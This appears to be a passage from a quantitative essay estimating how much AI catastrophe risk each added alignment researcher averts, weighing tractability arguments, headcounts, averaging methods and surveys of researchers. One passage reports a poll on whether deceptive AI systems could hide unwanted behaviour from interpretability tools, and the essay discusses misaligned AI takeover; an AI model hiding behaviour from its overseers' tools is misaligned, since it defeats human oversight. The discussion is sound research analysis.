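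At such a high total risk, the correction for later dangers matters again. If misalignment accounts for 95% of a 95% total risk, only about 10 worlds in 100 avoid a misalignment catastrophe, and other causes then destroy about half of those. Applying the same rate to the worlds that alignment research rescues would reduce 21 microdooms to 11. A pessimist who thinks aligned AI would handle the later dangers should choose an m closer to 100%, which makes the correction small.

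Other people think the total risk is far below 25%. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, collects several estimates. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%.

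If p is 5%, the optimist's 73 microdooms become 15. They become 9 at 3% and 1.1 at 0.38%. So a person can be very hopeful about alignment research and still think it averts less risk than the pessimist in the third row thinks it does. The tournament estimates cover only extinction and stop at 2100, so they are lower than estimates of all AI catastrophes would be. 80,000 Hours thinks both groups would probably give higher numbers now, because powerful AI seems closer than it did in 2022.

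The next table starts with the optimist's inputs and changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Microdooms per added career |
|---|---|
| No change | 73 |
| Misalignment fraction falls from 80% to 40% | 36 |
| Use chance falls from 90% to 20% | 16 |
| Solution chance falls from 80% to 5.1% | 4.6 |
| Solution chance falls from 80% to 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Total risk falls from 25% to 5% | 15 |
| Current field grows from 350 to 2,000 | 18 |
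| Enlarged field grows from 100,000 to 10 million | 40 |

Halving p, m, s or u halves the result, so the factors that matter most are the ones people disagree about most. The estimates of m derived earlier mostly lie between 40% and 80%, so settling m would change the result by about a factor of two. The solution chance, s, varies 800-fold in the table. Arguing about s is therefore probably more useful than arguing about m, at least between people who already agree on the total risk.

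### Whether the solution chance can be that low

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argues that problems rarely differ in tractability by as much as a hundredfold. Tractability here means the fraction of a problem that people can expect to solve with a given proportional increase in resources. Kwa was replying to people who agree that one problem is 300 times larger than another, but still want to put a lot of money into the smaller one because the larger one might be 100 times less tractable.

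Kwa starts with a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving if they double the resources spent on it. If a problem were ten times as tractable as this, one doubling would be sure to solve it, and people seldom find important problems like that. If a problem were a tenth as tractable as the baseline, people would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. For example, Kwa expects that a thousand times the resources would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis. Most problems that people seriously consider would then have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling, a hundredfold range.

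Growth from 350 researchers to 100,000 is 8.2 doublings. An 80% chance of a solution is therefore about 10% per doubling, almost exactly Kwa's baseline. For the pessimist who allows for a slowdown, the chance is 5.1%, or 0.6% per doubling, which is a little below the range. For the pessimist who rules out a slowdown, it is 0.012% per doubling, about 80 times less than the bottom of the range. Raising that figure to the bottom of the range would give about an 8% chance of a solution and a result of 9 microdooms instead of 0.11.

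This comparison omits the misalignment fraction and the use chance because they determine how much good a solution would do, and Kwa's argument is about how hard it is to find one.

Kwa allows three exceptions, and people who think alignment research is hopeless can appeal to all of them. One is that the problem may be impossible. For example, nobody researches teleportation, because the laws of physics may forbid it.

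Another exception would apply if nobody has a plan of attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had a way to begin, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. One reader thought this might apply to alignment, and pointed to a remark by MIRI's Rob Bensinger that the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. Many other researchers think they have one, so the exception applies only if MIRI is right about their plans.

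The last exception is that returns may be far from logarithmic. Kwa's example is a pile of rubbish in a garden, where each extra worker removes about the same amount until it is gone. Returns to alignment research could instead be worse than logarithmic. If each experiment depends on the results of the last, a thousand times as many researchers might finish only slightly sooner. AI safety organisations already report a shortage of senior people who can supervise newcomers, which would also make rapid growth less productive.

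This last exception is the best argument for a very low chance of a solution, because MIRI expects the research to take generations and companies may allow it only a few years. It is also a reason to think that more time would help, which is why the same pessimist can give research a 50% chance of success during a slowdown.

Still, putting the chance of a solution at 0.1% requires great confidence that one of the exceptions applies. Suppose research has no chance of success if an exception applies, and otherwise has an 8% chance, the bottom of Kwa's range. To get an average of 0.1%, someone must be about 99% sure that an exception applies. If they are 90% sure, the average is 0.8% and the result is 0.9 microdooms, about eight times the figure in the table.

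Kwa's range may not apply to every problem either. It comes from a few examples, and people tend to analyse problems that look at least somewhat feasible. In the discussion of Kwa's argument, one reader imagined a school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it, and thought the student would probably have more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours. Another reader disagreed, because a student who has tried every available method and can't learn new ones may have almost no chance. Alignment researchers can learn new methods, and a whole field is looking for them, so the first reader's view seems to fit them better. But the disagreement shows how much the 1% depends on intuition.

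The range also depends on how people define the problem. "Alignment" can mean making next year's models honest or aligning every possible superintelligence, and the tractability of these two problems could easily differ by more than a factor of 100. One reader suspected that we tend to define problems so that they are mostly unsolved but small enough to make progress on, which would make tractability look more uniform than it is.

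### How many people work on alignment now

The definition of the problem also affects the headcount. The figure of 350 for the whole AI safety workforce dates from 2023. The 2025 tally found about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical work and about 500 in areas such as policy. 80,000 Hours thinks this is probably too low, because the tally included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people now focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* adds that not all of them work on systems that might seek power against people's wishes. If "a few thousand" means 3,500 and the technical share is 55%, as in the tally, there are about 1,900 technical workers.

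Some independent evidence suggests that the tally missed people. It credited OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with a total of 85 technical safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, about 200 of them at OpenAI, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. That is 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce and more than four times the tally's number. The two counts may not cover the same work, since Mentat notes that Olson's leaves "safety" undefined. It could include, for example, people who stop chatbots from giving harmful medical advice.

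University researchers are even easier to miss. In 2026, two of the largest machine learning conferences accepted 999 papers that an AI classifier labelled as safety research. Researchers found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could check. The classifier used a broad definition of safety and only the titles and abstracts, so many of the papers without a known link may have little to do with catastrophe, though some must be relevant.

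The field is probably still growing quickly. *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an October 2026 article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, reported that demand for AI safety staff on LinkedIn had risen 91% in a year. That figure measures vacancies rather than people employed, and it includes policy and product work, so the number of alignment researchers may not have grown as fast.

With 2,000 current researchers, each figure is about a quarter as large:

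| | 350 researchers | 2,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Enough effort solves alignment | 73 | 18 |
| Governance is the main obstacle | 8 | 2.0 |
| Hopeless without a slowdown, 10% chance of one | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Hopeless without a slowdown, no chance of one | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The field is nearly six times as large, but the figures fall only to a quarter because reaching 100,000 people now takes 5.6 doublings instead of 8.2. The table is calculated as if these fewer doublings would remove the same share of today's risk, which is slightly generous. In the threshold model, if growth from 350 to 100,000 researchers has an 80% chance of producing a solution, success becomes certain at about 411,000. With the same upper limit, growth from 2,000 to 100,000 has a 73% chance, which makes the optimist's figure 17 instead of 18.

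Some people would use a much smaller headcount. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, argue that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The exceptions they list include the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably a new group called Sequent, and scattered individuals. They classify most other safety researchers' work as indirect, such as measuring what models can do or restricting what models can access. They don't say it is a mistake that most researchers work indirectly, and neither of them works on alignment.

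A commenter in the discussion of *PSA* called this a significant overstatement. The commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including research on how to supervise models on difficult tasks and how training generalises to new situations. The commenter conceded that such methods might fail during very rapid AI progress, but thought it a huge mistake to conclude that they don't help.

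N should be the number of people whose work contributes to the solution that s describes. Someone who thinks incremental work on present models counts should use at least a few hundred. The old figure of 350 may therefore still be reasonable for direct alignment research, though it is out of date for AI safety as a whole. They should then imagine 100,000 direct alignment researchers rather than people with any job in AI safety.

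Someone who accepts the strictest definition might put the size of the field at 50 people, an invented number. The optimist's inputs would then give 379 microdooms per added researcher, and the inputs of the pessimist who allows for a slowdown would give 29. These large numbers apply only to people who join that narrow field. Under the same assumptions, a newcomer who tests current models would get almost no credit, so 379 would overstate the value of an ordinary AI safety career.

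### Averaging the results

Suppose someone gives equal credence to the optimist, the person who blames governance and the pessimist who rules out a slowdown. With the original field of 350, their results are 73, 8 and 0.11 microdooms. The arithmetic mean is 27 microdooms, and 90% of it comes from the optimist's result. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three results' product, is 4 microdooms.

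Calculating expected value requires the arithmetic mean. A one-in-three chance that another researcher averts 73 microdooms adds about 24 microdooms to the expected value, even if research is nearly useless in the other cases. With the geometric mean, a single view on which research has zero value would make the whole average zero, however little credence someone gave that view.

The geometric mean is better suited to combining rough measurements of the same thing, each wrong by an unknown factor, as when Jurkovic's estimate needed correcting towards a prior expectation. Here the three figures come from incompatible accounts of the world, and the optimist's might be true.

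Averaging the inverse of these figures also gives the wrong result. On the same three views, averting one microdoom takes 0.014, 0.12 or 9.3 researchers. The mean is 3.1, which seems to imply that each researcher averts 0.32 microdooms, about 1/85 of the correct average. Donors who are used to comparing charities by the cost of saving a life could easily make this error.

Replacing the pessimist who rules out a slowdown with the one who allows a 10% chance raises the geometric mean from 4 to 15, but the arithmetic mean only from 27 to 29. So the chance of a slowdown greatly affects a convinced pessimist's estimate but has little effect on an undecided person's. The undecided person's estimate depends mainly on how likely they think the optimist is to be right. If they lower that probability to 10% and split the rest equally among the other views, the arithmetic mean falls from 27 to 11, and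 the optimist's view still accounts for two thirds of it.

This dependence on one view is uncomfortable. Karnofsky's warning about rough estimates applies most strongly to the optimist's figure, which is the largest, because overestimating any of its inputs raises the average substantially. The remedy is to examine those inputs and lower any that seem too high. Switching to the geometric mean would hide the problem without identifying which input is wrong.

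The result also depends on whether people average before or after they multiply. Across the three views, the mean misalignment fraction is 72%, the mean solution chance is 53% and the mean use chance is 67%. Multiplying these means gives an addressable share of 25% and a result of 32 microdooms, while multiplying within each view and then averaging gives the correct 27. The error arises because the inputs are correlated. Here, the person with the highest misalignment fraction also has the lowest solution chance.

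The error is much larger if the pessimist also has a higher total risk. With a total risk of 95% for the pessimist and 25% for the others, the three results are 73, 8 and 0.41 microdooms, and their mean is still 27. But the mean total risk is now 48%, and multiplying it by the other means gives 62 microdooms, more than twice the right answer. Multiplying the means combines the optimist's hopes for research with the pessimist's risk, and none of the three people believes in that combination. People who believe alignment is very hard tend to give a higher p and a lower s, so anyone who uses several people's estimates should calculate each person's result first and average only the results.

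## Checking the estimate against surveys of researchers

The shares calculated for the different views range from 0.09% to 58%, and all of them rest on illustrative inputs, so it would help to know what share people in the field would estimate. The closest anyone seems to have come to asking them is a two-question survey that MIRI's Rob Bensinger ran in May 2021. He contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at places such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied.

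Bensinger asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity does too little technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. Bensinger also asked how likely the same loss is to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

To make "too little" concrete, Bensinger suggested an ideal effort for comparison. Ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of their own brains, work together on technical safety for 200 subjective years, or 2 million researcher-years in total. They finish well before anyone builds AGI, and nothing else about the world changes. A field of 100,000 people would do half as much work in a decade, so the imagined effort is not absurdly large by the standards of the earlier calculations.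 The main difference is that the emulated researchers have twenty times as long to work.

### What the two answers imply

In the formula's terms, the answer about intentions is roughly p × m, the total risk times the misalignment fraction, and the answer about research is roughly p × m × s × u for the ideal effort. Dividing the second by the first gives s × u, which is 67% using the medians and 75% using the means. The addressable share, f, is this ratio times m, so with an m of 50% the 67% becomes 33%. Even 33% is too high for a realistic field, which has a deadline.

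The ratio of two medians can also differ from the typical person's ratio. Bensinger quoted comments from 19 respondents alongside their answers. Their ratios run from 20% to 200%, with a median of 83%. People who gave high probabilities were more likely to comment, so these 19 aren't a fair sample of the 44. The table shows six of the 19.

| Loss from too little research | Loss from AI not doing what deployers intended | Ratio | Reason given |
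|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 22% | Research is necessary, but so are many other things |
| 26% | 66% | 39% | Developers may apply a solution badly or not at all, alignment may always cost capability, or it may be impossible |
| 15% | 30% | 50% | The researchers hand over a blueprint, which the people building AGI may not follow |
| 25% | 30% | 83% | A civilisation willing to wait for this much research could avoid most of the risk |
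| 73% | 70% | 104% | Some other dangers from AI have technical solutions too |
| 10% | 5% | 200% | Research on this scale could also fix failures of coordination |

The respondent in the top row thinks misalignment is very likely to ruin the future and that even two centuries of research would remove less than a quarter of that danger. This is the "safety needs both" case from earlier. The respondent in the second row gives reasons that fall under both s and u, so we can't tell from the 39% how much of the pessimism is about science and how much is about developers.

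The blueprint answer is more helpful because the respondent also considered a version in which the researchers build the AGI themselves. In that version, the answer about research would have been about the same as the answer about intentions, which raises the ratio from 50% to about 100%. So for this respondent, nearly all of the shortfall comes from a low chance that the research is used. Another respondent counted failures to apply the research as part of "too little research", which in effect sets u at 100%.

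A ratio above 100% isn't necessarily a mistake. The two questions overlap, but each covers cases the other doesn't, and technical research might prevent some catastrophes that involve no misalignment. An estimate that counts those catastrophes needs a separate term for them, because f = m × s × u leaves them out.

The respondent in the fourth row points out that the ideal effort includes a slowdown. A world that spends 200 subjective years on safety before building AGI has already shown that it can tolerate delay. A reader of *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a companion post where people guessed the results in advance, worried that ten thousand capable researchers would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical, and would move into governance and moral philosophy. If told to stick to technical work, the reader thought, they would find ways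 to make the other work look technical. If respondents imagined the effort this way, their answers count the benefits of politics as benefits of technical research.

The wording greatly affected at least one respondent's answers, which were 10% for research and 50% for intentions. The 50% included futures in which AI never becomes advanced enough to do much of what people want. On a narrower reading of the intentions question, this respondent would have answered about 15%, raising the ratio from 20% to 67%.

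### Whose answers these are

Bensinger warned readers not to draw strong conclusions, partly because people's views may have affected whether they replied. The few respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean answer of 80% to the question about intentions, compared with about 21% at OpenAI. The results were less gloomy than Bensinger's 2017 guess that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the one about research. Of the 19 survey respondents who roughly fitted that description, 11 (58%) did.

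Neither question covers the total risk, so an estimator might take that figure from another source, but this can produce an impossible share. The survey on risk scenarios, which covered some of the same organisations nine months earlier, had a median estimate of 10% for any kind of existential catastrophe from AI. Dividing Bensinger's 20% by that 10% gives a share of 200%. The two surveys had different groups of respondents and different formats. The earlier one offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

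In that earlier survey, the same respondents also estimated the risk if people in effective altruism and related movements did no further work on AI safety or governance. Their mean estimate was 32% in that case, compared with 23% otherwise, which implies that the work they expected would remove 28% of the risk (60% using the medians). This isn't f either, because it covers governance as well as research and reflects only work people already expected. But it does suggest that these respondents didn't think the effort was hopeless.

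### Where the next dollar should go

More recent evidence seems to weaken the case for technical research. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the same total risk as in the worked calculations. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

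The organisers asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks "on the current margin". On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight lean towards less, while takeover by people using AI scored +0.78. Respondents could also choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which put it tenth of 14. If everyone had chosen three at random, about 21% would have chosen it. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often.

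Safety leaders were asked about the next dollar, and its value depends on how much people already spend, so their answers don't show that they think research can address only a small share of the risk. Suppose research has an addressable share of 40% and 2,000 people working on it, while advocacy has a share of 10% and only 100 people. If either field could grow to 100,000 people and the total risk is 25%, the formula for the marginal effect gives 13 microdooms for the next researcher and 36 for the next advocate. Someone with these beliefs should vote for advocacy even though they think research can remove four times as much risk.

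Another reason the vote on misaligned takeover is a poor guide to research is that money spent on that risk can also pay for advocacy, regulation or preparations for a slowdown. A view about money may also not apply to careers. In memos written for the event, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talent rather than funding. If so, an able researcher could contribute a lot even if another grant wouldn't.

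The small average also hides a split by timeline. Respondents whose median date for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for addressing misaligned takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. A short timeline leaves less time for research to succeed, but it also goes with a somewhat higher estimate of the risk (the correlation between AGI date and estimated risk is weak, at −0.25). So the lean towards more resources doesn't show that people with short timelines see a higher chance of a solution, because they may just be more worried about the risk.

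One of the commenters' two main complaints was about selection. They said the organisers had invited people from a fairly narrow intellectual circle, then recommended reading that argued for more work on takeover by humans, so it wasn't surprising that attendees favoured such work. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. That is a fair reply about the reading, but it doesn't address who was invited. One attendee thought that about two and a half of five major schools of thought were decently represented.

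The other complaint was that the wording was ambiguous. Some respondents may have taken "more resources" to mean that the whole field should grow, and so favored more for nearly everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget and marked some things down to offset what they marked up. A score of −0.14 could easily come from a mixture of the two interpretations.

*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, July 2026) dealt with part of this problem in a footnote. One poll asked people to compare work on preventing vast amounts of suffering with work on existential risk, and the footnote specified that this meant the best use of the next dollar, not which area matters more overall. Even so, one reader found many of the other statements so loosely worded that an answer could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions.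 Another had to change an answer considerably after learning what the question meant.

### Whether alignment is on track

Surveys about progress come closer to measuring the solution chance, but they still don't measure it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom had responded to a post on LessWrong. Asked whether they agreed that current research is on track to solve alignment before AGI, respondents most often chose "somewhat disagree". They also generally doubted that existing projects cover the plausible approaches well.

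Like the evidence from current models, these answers bear mainly on today's risk and provide little evidence about s. Berg and colleagues conclude that people should pursue more approaches, and are open about their own interest in neglected ones. Their conclusion is reasonable if the neglected approaches have a fair chance of working in time, but the survey answers don't establish that. The answers are also old, and some researchers have since become much more hopeful, including Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso, according to Transformer.

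The researchers in that survey were most enthusiastic about testing models for dangerous behaviour and about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. The 2026 polls, run by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), suggest that people don't expect interpretability to be enough. *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 84% of the members of the public who voted agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A panel of 14 researchers was close to evenly divided. One panellist thought that hiding would be possible only if developers trained hard against the tools or gave AI a lot of control over training, and that reasonable precautions would prevent it.

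This bears on s more directly than the question about being on track does, because a solution that people can't check doesn't count. But the voters came mainly through the Effective Altruism Forum, and CaML says that its panel was probably more interested in animals and extreme suffering than alignment researchers usually are. This evidence therefore justifies at most a small change to s.

### What AI researchers in general think

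Much larger surveys exist, mostly of people who don't work on safety. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that 80,000 Hours cited for its 5% median. Some respondents read a short account of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of those respondents, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think that working on it was more valuable at the time than working on other problems.

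These answers are consistent if respondents thought the problem was too hard, or too far away, for early work to achieve much. Respondents may also have thought other problems were pressing. Either way, "harder than other problems in AI" can't be turned into a probability, because it doesn't specify a budget or deadline. When asked about safety research in general, 70% wanted society to give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

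The same survey shows the risk of estimating m by comparing different people's answers. Among respondents asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind, 47% gave at least a 10% chance. Among those asked only about cases where people can't control advanced AI, 51% did. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but an estimator who compared the two groups would conclude that loss of control accounts for more than 100% of the risk.

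A general AI researcher's opinion on how hard alignment is may also be based on little knowledge of the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 33% of whom had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Field suspects that ignorance of the arguments explains some of the lack of worry. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the subject unconvincing have little reason to read about it.

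The largest survey so far, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 but had no question about how difficult alignment is. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe because they think this hides how uncertain and varied opinions are, so they asked people to name the one thing that worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, while 4.0% named alignment and control and 3.4% named existential risk.

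Those low figures are not estimates of m or of the total risk, because a researcher who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity might still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article about the same survey, likewise cautions against looking only at the figure for existential risk, because others worried about controlling advanced AI. The survey does show that people who work on AI safety are an unusual group, so a share based only on their opinions reflects whatever made them choose the field.

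### What to recheck when the numbers disagree

None of these surveys can replace a calculated share, and averaging their results with one would mix different quantities. They are more useful for catching inconsistencies in one person's beliefs. Bensinger's question about research gives a rough ceiling, because an ordinary field with a deadline shouldn't remove more risk than ten thousand emulated researchers with two centuries to work. The optimist's inputs imply that 100,000 researchers would remove 14.4 percentage points of risk. If that optimist would answer 10% to Bensinger's question, the two estimates conflict and at least one has to change. Most likely, the optimist ignored the deadline when estimating the chance of a solution, or assumed everyone would cooperate when estimating the chance that it would be used.

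The optimist's s × u is 72%, about what Bensinger's medians and means imply for the ideal effort. That agreement should be a little worrying, because it makes sense only if losing most of the 200 years hardly matters, or if the optimist has good reasons to be more hopeful than people were in 2021, such as AI doing much of the research.

For the pessimist who allows a 10% chance of a slowdown, s × u is under 5%, well below the lowest ratio among the 19 quoted respondents. This mismatch may be harmless, because someone who thinks that research will fail for lack of time should expect it to do far better with 200 years. Redoing the estimate without the time limit would test this. If the share rises sharply, the original low figure is a forecast about time and politics. If it stays near 5%, the pessimist must think that alignment is close to impossible or that developers would ignore a solution,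 and should check that the inputs reflect that. One of Bensinger's respondents gave 98% for research and 96% for intentions, so someone can be almost certain of disaster and still think that enough research would prevent nearly all of it.

The view that governance is the main obstacle implies an s × u of 16%, close to the 22% of the respondent who called research necessary but not sufficient. Both hold that research alone won't be enough, but they differ on m, which the ratio doesn't include. That is the value to recheck, because the respondent put the loss from misalignment at 90%, while the governance view attributes only 40% of the risk to it.

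An estimate can also differ from a survey result just because the two define catastrophe differently. Bensinger asked about a future drastically less valuable than it could have been, which might include a comfortable but disappointing one. Several attendees at the 2026 summit pointed out that, conversely, humans could permanently lose power in a future that still turns out well by human values. An estimator should decide which of these outcomes count as catastrophes before comparing percentages.

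A better survey would ask each person for three numbers: today's total risk, the risk if the alignment field grew to 100,000 people by a stated year, and the risk if every developer also had to use what the extra people found. Answers of 25%, 22% and 18% would imply an addressable share of 12%, because the larger field removes 3 of the 25 percentage points. Compulsory use would raise the reduction to 7 points, so the implied chance that developers would use the findings voluntarily is 3/7, or 43%.
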